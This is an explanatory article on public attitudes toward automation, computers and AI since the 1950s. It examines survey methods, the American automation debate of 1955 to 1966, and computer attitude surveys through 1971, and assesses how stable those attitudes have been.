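# Public attitudes toward computers, robots and AI since the 1950s, and how stable they have been

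## How surveys measure attitudes toward machines, and what stability means

Public attitudes toward computers, robots and artificial intelligence (AI) are the hopes, fears and judgements that people report when pollsters ask about these machines. Pollsters began asking in the 1950s, when the popular term was "automation", and continued through the eras of the mainframe, home computer, industrial robot and chatbot. The record is long but patchy, because different organisations asked different samples different questions and often dropped a question after a few years.

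Whether attitudes have been stable depends partly on what "stable" means. Attitudes are stable in aggregate if, for example, the same percentage of a population worries about machines year after year, even if many people change their minds in ways that cancel out. A few tools from survey research are needed to distinguish real change from noise, and to tell whether individuals' attitudes are stable as well as the aggregate.

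### Samples and margins of error

A survey of a few thousand people can represent a whole country only if they are chosen at random. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, has asked Americans about AI every year since 2021, drawing respondents from a standing pool of adults called the American Trends Panel. According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), Pew mails invitations to a random sample of addresses from the Postal Service's delivery list and recruits the adult in each household who has the next birthday. About 12% of those it approaches answer the recruitment survey, and 74% of the people it then invites agree to join. Of those who joined, 40% were still active when the June 2026 survey began, and 86% of the panellists selected for that survey completed it. Multiplying these rates gives an overall response rate of 3%.

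Pew tries to correct for this by weighting, which means counting the answers of under-represented groups more heavily until the sample matches the population on age, education, race, party, religion and several other traits. Weighting can correct only for traits that the pollster measures. This matters in a survey about AI because people who dislike technology may decline to join a panel that works mostly over the internet (3,362 of the 3,488 respondents in June 2026 answered online). Pew also weights on how often people use the internet, which should correct part of the problem, though probably not all of it.

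The margin of error covers only the chance variation that comes from drawing a random sample. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* explains that a margin of plus or minus 3 points at the 95% confidence level means that if a pollster ran the same survey 100 times, about 95 of the results would fall within 3 points of the true figure. For a percentage near 50 in a simple random sample of n people, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/n). With 3,488 people, that comes to 1.7 points. Pew publishes 1.8 because weighting makes an estimate somewhat less precise, which statisticians call the design effect.

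Comparing two surveys requires a new margin, since each brings its own error. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. In June 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel W173* (2025), 50% of 5,023 respondents were more concerned than excited, with a margin of 1.6 points. A year later the figure was 52% of 3,488, with a margin of 1.8, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). For independent samples, the margin on the difference is the square root of the summed squares:

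√(1.6² + 1.8²) = √5.80 ≈ 2.4 points

The estimated change is therefore a rise of 2 points, give or take 2.4, which gives a range from a fall of 0.4 points to a rise of 4.4. That range includes zero, so the two surveys show no detectable change, though a rise of 3 or 4 points would also fit the results. Pew rounds to whole percentages, so the unrounded gap between the two results could be anywhere from 1 to 3 points. Both samples come from the same panel, so some people probably answered twice, which would make the true margin slightly smaller than 2.4. With a result this borderline, a third survey is needed before calling the change a trend. The 14-point rise between December 2022 and the summer of 2023 is far too large for sampling error to explain.

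### What a level percentage can hide

Most evidence on public opinion comes from repeated cross-sections, surveys that draw new respondents each time. They can show that the population changed, but identifying which individuals changed requires a panel study, which surveys the same people again. Pew draws its respondents from a standing panel but publishes its AI results as population percentages for each date, so readers can use them only as cross-sections.

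Breaking a total down by group shows some of the changes it can hide. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI was 52% in both 2023 and 2026. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that over those three years, concern rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. It barely changed in the other age groups.

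Subgroups have wider margins of error than the full sample because they are smaller. If only 300 people under 30 had answered in each year, the margin would be about 5.7 points for each reading and about 8 points for the difference, or a little more after weighting. Shifts of 12 and 13 points would still exceed that, but individual people may not have changed their minds to that extent. In three years, about a quarter of the 18-to-29 group ages out and new 18-year-olds replace them, so part of the rise may come from this turnover.

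Republicans and Democrats also moved in opposite directions. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, found that concern among Republicans fell 9 points between 2023 and 2025, to 50%, while concern among Democrats rose from 46% to 51%. The partisan gap disappeared, but the national figure fell by only 2 points, so the change can't be seen from the total alone.

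### The effect of the question

Margins of error also don't account for wording effects, which are differences in answers caused by how a pollster phrases a question or its response options. Researchers detect these effects with split-ballot experiments, in which they give two versions of a question to comparable random halves of a sample. Kalton and Schuman (1982) point out in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* that opinions can't be checked against an outside fact, so these experiments can show that two versions produce different answers but usually not which version is better.

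The middle option is a well-studied example. In the 1970s and early 1980s, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans whether marijuana laws should be stricter or less strict, with and without the choice of keeping them as they were. The survey-methods article *Middle alternatives revisited* recounts that offering a midpoint on this and similar questions drew more people into the middle, and that in Schuman and Presser's experiments they came from the two sides in roughly equal proportion. Other researchers found that the balance between the sides did shift, but only slightly and not in a consistent direction.

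In 2026, 37% of Pew's respondents chose the middle option. If Pew removed that option and those people split in the same ratio as everyone else, the share "more concerned" would rise from 52% to about 84%. If they split evenly, it would rise to about 70%. Both figures are hypothetical, but they show how much the reported level of concern could change without any change in people's attitudes.

People who have no opinion can also choose a midpoint. In 2008, *Middle alternatives revisited* asked a British sample of 3,113 people about nanotechnology, genetically modified food and the European Commission. Whenever someone answered "neither/nor", the interviewer asked whether they held a view in the middle or had no opinion. The paper concludes that "neither/nor" is a way of saying "I don't know" without admitting ignorance. Pew's midpoint is less prone to this problem because "equally concerned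 and excited" describes a mixture of feelings, but someone who has never given AI much thought could still easily choose it.

A trend series, the same question put to comparable samples at several dates, is therefore more useful than a set of separate polls. Even in a good series, though, the wording can change. In 2021 Pew referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short definition; from 2022 it dropped the words "computer programs" from the question. The two results, 37% and 38%, are so close that the change probably did little to distort the trend.

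### Whether people hold the opinions they report

People will usually answer a question about a machine even if they have never thought about it. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the American political scientist Philip Converse argued that very many people answer survey questions on subjects they have never thought about. His evidence came from a panel survey, in which interviewers asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two consecutive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance.

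Converse ruled out the possibility that people were simply changing their minds. If opinions drift, an answer from two years ago should predict today's answer better than one from four years ago, but the 1956 answers predicted those of 1960 as well as the 1958 answers did. This pattern fitted a public in which some people had fixed opinions and the rest answered at random. The fit was almost perfect on a question about the roles of government and private business in housing and electric power. In a simplified version of the model, a share s of the public has fixed views and everyone else matches their earlier answer half the time, so the total share of matching answers is s + (1 − s)/2. Setting this equal to 13/20 gives an s of 30%. The other 70% would be giving what Converse later called "non-attitudes".

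That conclusion provoked a long dispute, which Tom W. Smith reviewed in *Nonattitudes* (1981). Christopher Achen reanalysed the same interviews and blamed vague questions, which can lead a person with a settled view to take different sides on different days. Converse could partly answer this, because people who brought up a topic unprompted gave much steadier responses to the same questions. Smith doubted that the public divides neatly into people with attitudes and people without them, and thought it more likely that attitudes shade into non-attitudes by degrees. But he was sure that some answers did not reflect real opinions. When a 1978 survey asked people to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative, 4.7% said "don't know" if the interviewer did not mention that option, and 22.4% if the interviewer did. In an older study of adults in Champaign-Urbana, Illinois, between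 14% and 47% of those who could not define a term in a question still gave an opinion on that question.

The political scientists Page and Shapiro (1988) replied in *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public* by defending the collective opinion of the public. They collected 1,128 policy questions that American pollsters had asked at least twice between 1935 and the late 1980s. Opinion moved by less than 6 points on 58% of them. Of 173 questions asked often enough to reveal quick reversals, only 18% showed any. Where opinion did move, Page and Shapiro could nearly always trace the change to gradual social and economic developments, major events or new information in the news. They also argued that people answering at random could not have produced the stability, because the results differed widely from question to question in ways that made sense.

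The fixed threshold of 6 points was a crude test of whether opinion had changed. Barabas, in *Reassessing Public Opinion Stability*, objected that it ignores sample size and that smaller changes can be statistically significant. The Pew comparison supports his objection, since with samples of that size a change of 3 points would be significant.

Both findings can be true because random answers cancel out in the total. But they also dilute changes in real opinion. If the 30% with fixed views in the stripped-down model divide 80 to 20 on a question, and the people answering at random divide evenly, the poll result is 59%. If those with real views then shift to 90 to 10, the result is 62%. Their 10-point change moves the total by only 3 points, which is close to the limit of what even a large survey can detect. Stable poll results may therefore hide considerable change among people with real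 views.

Lopsided results on AI questions limit how many respondents can have been guessing at random. In 2026, 71% of Pew's respondents expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States and 5% expected more. If guessers spread themselves evenly over the four answers offered, that 5% means no more than about 20% of the sample can have been guessing. But an answer invented on the spot need not be random. People with no prior opinion may draw on a film or last week's headline, and if most of them draw on similar material, the result will look like a firm majority. Such a majority could reverse quickly when the material changes.

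Familiarity should reduce the problem, since Converse found the least stability where people had the least information. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who had heard or read "a lot" about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 47% in June 2025, while the share who had heard nothing fell from 15% to 5%. However, people have not yet divided into firm camps over AI. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) sorted 40,960 people in 24 countries into eleven groups by their broader values, without using their views on AI. The share who judged AI good for humanity ranged only from 49% to 62% across the groups, and most of the disagreement was within groups.

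### Changing names for the machines

No single survey question has been asked from the 1950s to the present, partly because the words have changed their meaning. To a factory worker in 1955, "automation" meant self-regulating machinery on a production line and the layoffs that might follow. A "computer" was at first a room-sized machine that belonged to a government department or a large company, and most people who answered questions about it had never touched one. By the 1990s the word referred to something on a desk at home. "Robot" has covered welding arms, film characters and vacuum cleaners. In 2021 Pew defined AI using the examples of recognising speech or pictures; five years later many respondents would think first of a chatbot that writes their emails.

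Even at one date, the term "AI" covers different things. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies and found that public attitudes vary with how AI is used. People tend to welcome it where it seems to extend human ability, as in medical diagnosis, and distrust it where it seems to replace judgement or threaten rights, as in surveillance.

Pollsters have also been slow to repeat their questions. As late as April 2025, Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (2025), knew of no comprehensive, long-running tracker of AI attitudes in the United States. They warned that answers change with small differences in terminology and with whether a question covers the next five years or a lifetime. *Heterogeneous Ordinal Structure Learning with Bayesian Nonparametric Complexity Discovery*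 (2026), a statistical paper, compared four Pew surveys from 2021 to 2024 and found that only two of nine AI topics appeared in at least three of them.

Some older question wordings are still in use. Dreksler and colleagues cite a question about "machines with the ability to think for themselves", which names no technology. In January 2023, 73% of American adults said such machines would hurt jobs and the economy, almost the same share as in April 2015. Opinion could have changed between those two surveys.

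Levels from different eras are therefore not comparable. If 40% feared automation in one decade and 50% feared AI in another, the 10-point gap could reflect a real difference in attitudes, a wording effect, or a difference between the two technologies. Comparisons across eras are more reliable when they use the direction and timing of changes within each series, including whether concern rose or fell, how fast, and what else was happening at the time.

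### Three explanations and their timing

The timing of shifts in opinion is also the best available evidence of their causes. Page and Shapiro traced such shifts to social and economic change, events and news, which suggests three possible causes of changes in attitudes toward machines.

The simplest explanation is that people respond to what machines can do. If so, concern or enthusiasm should shift soon after a visible advance reaches the public, and the shift should last, because machines rarely lose abilities. An advance that stays in the laboratory should have little effect. People who use the new machine should change their attitudes first, and attitudes should change little between advances.

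If the media drive attitudes, opinion should follow the amount and tone of coverage, whether or not the technology has changed, and it should move among people who have never used the machine. The response should be quick. When Page and Shapiro compared policy questions that pollsters had repeated within weeks or months, the content of television news in between accounted for most of the change. It should also fade as editors move on, as in Anthony Downs's "issue-attention cycle", where public alarm about a problem subsides, often before anyone has solved it. (Demand for regulation may obey a further rule, "thermostatic" opinion, falling once government supplies the policy and rising when government cuts back.)

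If fear of machines depends instead on employment, it should rise with an employment shock (a sudden increase in job losses or fall in hiring, from any cause) and ease when hiring recovers. It should rise even in a recession unrelated to technology, and most among workers whose own jobs look at risk. A long rise in concern during years of full employment would count against this explanation, unless people were reacting to job losses they expected.

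The capability, media and employment explanations are hard to separate. A striking new machine makes headlines the day it appears, so attitudes should start to change at the same time under both the capability and media explanations, which differ only in whether the change should last. Employers may blame a new technology for layoffs they would have made anyway, so employment is also linked to the news. And a survey can't date a change more precisely than the interval between its readings, which is a year or more for most of these questions.

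## The American automation debate of 1955 to 1966

The word "automation" entered American politics in the mid-1950s, and for about ten years unions, employers, presidents and journalists argued over whether self-regulating machines would put millions out of work. The period is a useful first test of the three explanations because employment fell in two recessions and then recovered strongly, while companies kept installing computers. The polling consists of only a few surveys with different questions, so they don't form a trend series.

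### How automation became a public issue

In 1955 Walter Reuther, president of the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a union federation, warned a joint committee of Congress that unplanned automation could bring mass unemployment. TIME's *Automation* reported his main example, an automatic production line for engine blocks where 41 workers did a job that had once taken 117. Reuther expected electronic controls to run entire plants and offices one day.

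Unions could use this argument in contract negotiations that spring. The United Automobile Workers, negotiating for 325,000 production workers at General Motors, demanded that the company guarantee them 52 weeks of pay a year. According to *Economic Changes from Automation*, in the trade magazine *Computers and Automation*, the spread of automatic machinery was one reason the union pressed so hard for the guarantee.

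Employers answered that automation was nothing new. Benjamin Fairless, the chairman of United States Steel, gave a speech in February 1955 that the Foundation for Economic Education, a free-market organisation, published as *More Machines Mean More Jobs* (1955). He pointed out that the number of jobs had grown by 35% between 1939 and 1953, while the population had grown by 22%. Starting from 1939 helped his case, because unemployment was still high from the Depression that year.

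In October 1955 a subcommittee of the same joint committee held the first of the big congressional inquiries, published as *Automation and Technological Change* (Joint Committee on the Economic Report, 1955). Members had become interested in automation the previous winter, when they reviewed the President's economic report and noticed how much depended on rising productivity.

None of this followed a sudden loss of jobs. Unemployment averaged 4.4% in 1955, down from 5.5% the year before, and the car industry built a record 7.9 million cars that year. Reuther was talking about jobs that might disappear later.

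### Two recessions

The fear became more plausible when unemployment rose, from an official annual average of 4.3% in 1957 to 6.8% in 1958. One American family in four lost work or had its hours cut in that recession, according to a University of Michigan survey reported secondhand in the International Socialist Review (1958). A second recession ran from April 1960 to February 1961. The monthly unemployment rate rose from 5.0% in June 1959 to 7.1% in May 1961, according to *Automation and Job Loss* (2014) on the economics blog Conversable Economist.

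People were most worried that the recoveries were incomplete. Unemployment was about 3% at the end of the Korean War in 1953, and at the peak of each later business cycle it was higher than at the previous peak. An ordinary recession could not explain that pattern, so some people suspected that the new machines were the cause.

In February 1961, with 5.4 million Americans out of work, TIME's *The Automation Jobless* reported that many labour experts put much of the blame on automation. They had very little evidence, because nobody had separated the jobs lost to machines from those lost to the downturn. The head of the Illinois labour department still said that most of his state's 315,000 unemployed were victims of automation.

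The most widely quoted estimate came from John Snyder, president of U.S. Industries, who said that machines were replacing 40,000 workers a week, or about 2 million a year. The Detroit Free Press reporter Robinson (1965), in *Machines Haven't Licked Man Yet*, found no reliable figures to support it. Government economists told him that 1.5 to 2 million jobs disappeared each year, but mostly because firms went bankrupt, factories grew obsolete or customers switched brands. Employers created 2.5 to 3.5 million other jobs each year. The economists put the losses in manufacturing between 1950 and 1960 at an average of only 187,000 jobs a year.

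Politicians took up the issue before anyone had settled the numbers. As a candidate, John F. Kennedy told a union convention that automation could bring either a brighter future or economic distress (Kennedy, *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy at the AFL-CIO Convention*, 1960). As president, he asked Congress in May 1961 for a programme to train or retrain several hundred thousand workers over four years, and Congress passed the Manpower Development and Training Act in 1962. In January 1962, on receiving a report from his advisory committee on labour and management, Kennedy (1962) called the automation problem "as important as any we face". That year the Bureau of Labor Statistics also published *Implications of Automation and Other Technological Developments* (1962), a selected and annotated bibliography.

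### The surveys beside the unemployment rate

Four surveys give some idea of what ordinary people thought. Fairless cited a poll of factory workers in his 1955 speech. Nangle questioned the staff of an insurance company before and after it installed a computer, and reported the results in *The Effectiveness of Communications in Preparation for Change in an Insurance Company*. The pollster Louis Harris asked Americans about automation at work in 1965, and Marist Poll's *Time Machine* recounts the result. *Technological Advance in an Expanding Economy, 1967*, catalogued as Mueller (1984), reports interviews that Eva Mueller of the University of Michigan conducted with a cross-section of the labour force in 1967.

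| Date of survey | Who answered | Subject | Result | Average US unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1954 | More than 1,000 factory workers | Using more "new and improved machines" | About 3 to 1 in favour | 5.5% (1954) |
| Late 1954 | The same workers | More "automation" | 3 to 2 against | 5.5% (1954) |
| November 1957 and May 1958 | Staff of one insurance company | Readiness for changes at work | Fell most among those who disbelieved management | 4.3% (1957), 6.8% (1958) |
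| 1965 | Americans | Whether automation threatened them at work | 8% felt threatened; over three in four expected no difference | 4.5% (1965) |
| 1967 | Cross-section of the labour force | Effects of machine changes on pay, job security and job content | Interviews about experience, not a forecast | 3.8% (1967) |

The factory workers of 1954 were judging a policy for industry, while Harris's respondents in 1965 were judging their own prospects. Factory workers also had more reason than most people to think about automation. The change from a hostile majority to an untroubled one therefore doesn't show that fear fell along with unemployment.

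The 1954 poll is more useful as evidence that wording affected the answers. Leaving aside the undecided, 75% of workers favoured new machines (3 to 1), but only 40% favoured automation (3 to 2 against). If the same people took a side on both questions, at least 35% of them favoured new machines but opposed automation. With a thousand respondents, chance alone could not produce a gap of that size.

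Fairless thought that the two questions meant the same thing and that union propaganda had made the word "automation" frightening. But a worker could reasonably welcome a better drill and oppose a production line that needed 41 people instead of 117, and in 1954 "automation" would have suggested the production line. The poll can't show whether people were reacting to the word or to what it stood for. Our account of it also comes from an employer who was arguing a case and paraphrased the questions.

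### The 1965 Harris poll and its comparison with 2025

Harris's respondents seemed surprisingly calm for the time. According to Marist Poll's summary, only 8% of Americans said they felt threatened by automation at work, and more than three in four said it would make no difference. Marist doesn't give the exact wording of the question or the sample size.

The historian Andrew McGee, in *Confronting Automation*, describes an "automation panic" that gripped both the press and the public in the mid-1960s. If he means that most people feared for their own jobs, the Harris poll contradicts him. It doesn't rule out a panic about the country, since a person who felt safe at work could still expect automation to ruin other people. Journalists at the time tended to locate the fear among people like themselves. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, a long article in Fortune magazine, attributed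 the worry about mass unemployment to "columnists and commentators" and dismissed it. (He took more seriously the fear that computers might come to outthink people.)

A low national figure can also hide much greater fear in some places. Coal mining lost 46% of its jobs between 1947 and 1954. If people in mining regions and factory towns were badly frightened while office workers elsewhere were not, the national result could still have been 8%.

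Marist Poll compares the 8% with an April 2025 survey of Americans by the Quinnipiac University Poll (2025), in which 56% expected AI to reduce job opportunities, 13% expected it to increase them and 24% expected no change. Marist concludes that opinion shifted as the technology improved.

The two figures can't support that conclusion, because Harris asked about the respondent's own work and Quinnipiac asked about jobs in general. A nurse who expects AI to eliminate clerical work but feels secure in nursing would be in Quinnipiac's 56% but not Harris's 8%, even if her views had never changed. Later polls repeatedly show that people are less likely to expect job losses in their own work than in general. Bowman and O'Neil cite a 2017 Gallup survey in which only 13% thought it likely that new technology would eliminate their job within five years.

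Americans may well have become more worried since 1965. To find out, a pollster would have to ask Harris's question again, or find and repeat a 1960s question about the total number of jobs. Even then, "automation" and "AI" would refer to different machines. Marist also infers from the 8% that Americans in 1965 saw technology as a tool to help workers, not replace them. But people who thought machines would replace someone else could have given the same answer.

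### Studies inside the workplace

Harris's respondents were mostly guessing about the future. John Nangle, a doctoral student in psychology at Michigan State University, studied workers whose employer was getting a computer. The company, a medium-sized Midwestern insurer with about 400 full-time employees, installed an IBM 650 in December 1957 to check insurance agents' calculations and process policies written in the home office. The staff most affected at first were the key-punch operators, accountants, office-systems staff and internal auditors.

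Nangle surveyed the employees in November 1957, a month before the machine arrived, and again in May 1958. The surveys drew 283 and 295 responses, and he kept about 250 people after discarding faulty questionnaires. He compared each person's answers across the two surveys, which makes this a small panel study.

Management had tried to prepare employees for the computer. The president sent out bulletins, the company magazine ran five articles, and home-office staff attended special meetings. Nangle measured how well employees remembered what the company had told them and how much they believed it. He compared each score with employees' feelings about the computer and with the change in their general readiness to accept new ways of working.

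Knowing more made no detectable difference to either outcome. Belief did make a difference to readiness for change, which fell most among the strongest disbelievers between the two surveys and stayed about the same among people with moderate belief. Disbelievers were not significantly more hostile to the computer. Nangle advised companies to put less effort into supplying facts and more into earning employees' confidence in how they handled change.

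The advice is sensible, but the evidence behind it is modest. Nangle tested four relationships and only one was statistically significant. Even if none of the four were real, independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive about 19% of the time. His nine-question measure of readiness had a reliability of only 0.42, where 1 means no random error, and subtracting one noisy score from another usually adds to the noise. He also had no similar company without a computer for comparison, and a recession deepened between the two surveys. Some employees may have become warier of change because people around them were losing their jobs.

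Mueller surveyed a cross-section of the whole United States labour force through in-person interviews, because one company's staff can't represent a national workforce. She asked how machine changes had affected income, promotion, steadiness of work, unemployment, job satisfaction and the need for training. A sample of the labour force can include people whom machines pushed into another job or out of work, whereas a survey inside a company misses anyone who has already left.

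The study also relied on people's memories, and someone laid off in a general downturn may not know whether a machine was the cause. Unemployment averaged 3.8% in 1967, so a worker displaced by a new machine could find another job far more easily than in 1958 or 1961. Favourable experiences from a time when jobs were plentiful don't show how people would have judged the same machines in a slump.

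### The commission of 1966

Congress decided to investigate automation just as the labour market was improving. The Senate Subcommittee on Employment and Manpower took up the proposal for a national commission in July 1964, in hearings published as *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964), and President Lyndon Johnson signed the bill on 19 August. By then unemployment had fallen back to about 5%. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books later wrote that the commission's purpose was to "exorcise the specter of technological unemployment".

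The 14 members included Reuther, the economist Robert Solow, the sociologist Daniel Bell and, at first, Snyder, the source of the 40,000-a-week estimate. When Snyder died in April 1965, Johnson replaced him with Thomas J. Watson Jr. of IBM. Watson took no part in recommendations involving computers because his company made them. Bell told Robinson at the time of the first meeting that "nobody knows a damn thing about it".

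In its 1966 report, *Technology and the American Economy*, the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress rejected the claim that automation had caused the high unemployment of the previous decade and blamed weak demand for goods and services instead.

Its reasoning was partly arithmetic. When productivity rises, employers need fewer hours of work to produce the same output, and when the labour force grows, more people need jobs. Unemployment therefore falls only if

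growth in output > growth in productivity + growth in the labour force − decline in average hours worked

Output grew by 5.2% a year between 1947 and 1953. From 1953 to 1960 it grew by only 2.4% a year, while labour force growth rose from about 1% to 1.5% a year. The commission calculated that an extra 0.4 points of annual growth would have kept unemployment from rising. The figure is plausible, because a shortfall of 0.4 points a year over seven years comes to 2.8 points, close to the actual rise in unemployment from about 3% to 5.6%.

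The commission also looked for signs that technological progress had suddenly accelerated. Output per hour in the private economy had grown by 2% a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War, and by 3.2% a year between 1947 and 1965. Much of the difference came from farming, and without it growth rose only from 2% to 2.5%. A study of 20 major inventions found that the average time from discovery to a commercial product had fallen from 37 years in the early twentieth century to 14 years after 1945. The members concluded that progress had become faster but without a sharp break, and they expected none in the next ten years.

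Critics had a serious objection to the demand explanation. *Automation and the State*, a 1960s essay in Commentary, argued that the economy had recently grown by as much as 6% a year without creating jobs for displaced, young and unskilled workers. On this view, the unemployed were unsuited to the jobs that growth produced, so more spending would not help them.

The expansion that followed was a fairly good test. If most of the unemployed had been unemployable, extra demand should have pushed up prices and wages while unemployment stayed high. Instead, after the tax cuts of 1964, unemployment fell to 3.8% by February 1966. The Vietnam War added to demand toward the end, but employers were still hiring people whom automation had supposedly made redundant. This counts against automation as the main cause of high overall unemployment, but it shows much less about how individual workers fared.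 The commission, which wrote that "technology eliminates jobs, not work", agreed that machines had thrown particular people out of work in particular places. Factories still had 700,000 fewer production and maintenance jobs than at the end of the Korean War.

Reuther and four other members thought the report lacked urgency, while Philip Sporn and Patrick Haggerty thought it understated the benefits of technology. All the members nevertheless signed its ambitious recommendations, which included public jobs for people who could find no other work, a minimum income for every family, 14 years of free public education, a national computerised system for matching workers to vacancies, and help for families who had to move.

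Congress did not go on to guarantee public jobs or a minimum income for everyone. The main measures of the period to become law, the retraining act of 1962 and the tax cut of 1964, passed before the commission met.

### Whether the worry faded

By early 1965 the press had changed its tone. Robinson recalled forecasts from 1957 and 1958 that unemployment would reach 10% in 1965, and described automation as a monster that had turned out to be "a surprisingly tame pussycat". Manufacturers had added more than a million production workers in three years, after losing nearly 300,000 in the previous three. In an adjacent article, Tom Kleene reported that the three big car companies employed almost 800,000 people. General Motors had nearly as many workers as in the record year of 1955. Chrysler had cut its American workforce from 165,000 to 104,000, but the industry attributed this mostly to earlier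 overstaffing.

The commission's chairman, the economist Howard Bowen, also wrote in his introduction to the 1966 report that public concerns had shifted since Congress passed the law, and that people were now worrying about inflation. He cited no polls, and the Harris result can't confirm a shift because there is no earlier answer to the same question. It is therefore unknown whether more than 8% of Americans would have felt threatened in 1961.

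If worry did fade, the machines probably weren't the reason. Private industry had used computers for more than a decade, and by 1965 at least 20,000 were in general use outside government, with about 500 more arriving each month. If people had been reacting mainly to what machines could do, their concern should have grown, unless experience with computers had reassured them. Employment fits the timing better, since the alarm grew in the recessions and eased in the recovery. But it can't explain why the argument began in 1955, a prosperous year when unions were already bargaining over jobs they expected to lose. The surveys also can't separate the effect of employment from that of news coverage, because reporters wrote about the menace of automation when unemployment was high and wrote that the menace hadn't arrived when factories were hiring.

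## What people believed about computers, 1963 to 1995

The automation polls of the 1950s and 1960s dealt with machines in the workplace. In 1963 the American researcher Robert Lee asked a national sample about the computer itself, including whether it was exciting, would improve ordinary life and could make better decisions than people. He published the results in *Social Attitudes and the Computer Revolution* (1970). *Social Correlates of Public Attitudes Toward New Communication Technologies* (Reese, Shoemaker and Danielson, 1987) dates the survey to 1963 and summarizes it as showing that people saw the computer as awesome but useful.

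### Lee's two beliefs

Lee concluded that people held two beliefs about computers. One was that a computer is a useful tool that serves human purposes. The other was that it is more like an autonomous thinking machine, powerful enough to inspire awe. He found that the two were independent, so how strongly someone held the first belief gave almost no clue to how strongly they held the second.

Lee's statements stayed in use for two decades. Noble and O'Connor's 1986 study of an Australian university library, *Attitudes toward Technology as Predictors of Online Catalog Usage*, reused many of them, including some with dated wording ("electronic brain machines", the "man-in-space" programme). Some statements reflected a view of the computer as a tool that will bring ordinary people a better life or free them for more interesting work. Others reflected a view of it as a thinking machine, with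 no limit to what it can do or with better judgment than people on important decisions.

Lee separated the two beliefs with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding sets of questions that people tend to answer alike. Researchers who use it assume that a few unobserved attitudes, called factors, influence the answers to many questions. Noble and O'Connor, for example, put 15 statements to 271 library users in 1984 and looked for two factors, which they named distrust and positive acceptance. Each statement has a "loading" on each factor, which is roughly the correlation between the answers to that statement and the factor.

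| Statement | Loading on distrust | Loading on acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Computers refuse to trust their users | 0.632 | 0.065 |
| Computers have minds of their own | 0.614 | 0.055 |
| Computers are exciting and fascinating | 0.052 | 0.613 |
| Computers will free people for more interesting work | −0.199 | 0.615 |

When the factors are uncorrelated, the loadings predict how closely the answers to any two statements, A and B, should go together:

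predicted correlation = (A's distrust loading × B's distrust loading) + (A's acceptance loading × B's acceptance loading)

For the first two statements this gives 0.632 × 0.614 + 0.065 × 0.055, or about 0.39. For the first and third it gives 0.632 × 0.052 + 0.065 × 0.613, or about 0.07. Library users who thought that computers refused to trust them tended to think that computers had minds of their own, but were about as likely as anyone else to find computers exciting. Some statements did not belong mainly to either factor. For example, the claim that computers make important decisions better than people had loadings of 0.325 and 0.318.

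The independence of the two factors is partly an assumption, because Noble and O'Connor used varimax rotation, which keeps factors uncorrelated whatever the answers are. Two uncorrelated factors can describe the answers reasonably well even if two mildly opposed factors would describe them better.

Another problem is acquiescence, the tendency of some people to agree with almost any statement. Suppose a person's answer to a favourable statement is t + a, where t is how much they like computers and a is how readily they agree with things. Their answer to an unfavourable statement is then −t + a. If t and a are unrelated, the covariance between the two answers across the whole sample is

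variance of a − variance of t

If people differ as much in their readiness to agree with any statement (acquiescence) as in how much they like computers, their answers to two exactly opposite statements will be uncorrelated, and the opinions will look independent. Acquiescence is probably not strong enough to explain all of Lee's result, but it would push any survey of agree-or-disagree statements in that direction.

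If Lee was right that the two beliefs are independent, though, polls that make people choose between hope and fear can be misleading. Suppose 60% of people think computers are useful tools and 40% think they are awesome thinking machines. Then 24% of people hold both beliefs (0.6 × 0.4) and another 24% hold neither, so such a poll would poorly describe nearly half the public. Changes in the answers would also be hard to interpret, because fear can grow without anyone losing faith in the benefits. The 37% who chose the middle of Pew's scale in 2026 could include people with strong feelings of both kinds and people with hardly any.

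### Mixed feelings in 1971

In 1971 TIME magazine and the American Federation of Information Processing Societies (AFIPS), an association of computing organisations, sponsored a national survey of Americans. According to Reese and colleagues, a little more than half thought computers were dehumanising people and making them too dependent, while a larger share thought computers would improve their lives. Since both groups were majorities, some people must have held both views. *Public Believes Computers Make Life Better But Expresses Major Concerns* (1972), an article in the magazine *Computer*, appears to be about the same survey.

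The same mixture appeared in Canada. The Department of Communications hired a polling firm, the Social Survey Research Centre, to find out whether households would accept computer services delivered to a home terminal. The firm held discussion groups in Toronto and Montreal in late 1970, used them to write a questionnaire, and surveyed 1,030 people across the country in June 1971. It published its main findings in *The Public Looks at Computer Services* (1972) and the detailed tables in a 1971 volume with the same title.

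| Statement about computers | Canadians who agreed, June 1971 |
|---|---|
| They will provide more leisure time | 73% |
| They will cause unemployment | 70% |
| They make you think individuals are just becoming numbers | 62% |
| They will make people think less | 55% |
| There is almost no limit to what they can do | 53% |
| They will mean a higher standard of living | 47% |
| People are going too far in using them | 43% |
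| They can make some important decisions better than people | 35% |
| They will take over our personal lives | 28% |
| They can think the way humans can | 14% |

The 1972 summary gives 70% as the share of people who expected computers to cause unemployment "or" serious errors, but the tables show that 70% agreed specifically that computers would cause unemployment, while 24% disagreed. Women were more worried about unemployment than men (78% against 62%), and people in households earning under $5,000 a year were more worried than those in households earning $12,000 or more (73% against 57%).

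The Canadians were judging jobs in general, not their own as in the 1965 Harris poll, so the 70% is closer in subject to the 71% of Americans who told Pew in 2026 that AI would lead to fewer jobs. The two percentages are almost the same, though 55 years apart. But they come from different countries, and the questions had different formats. Pew offered four answers, while the Canadians accepted or rejected a statement, and people's tendency to agree with statements would have raised the 70%.

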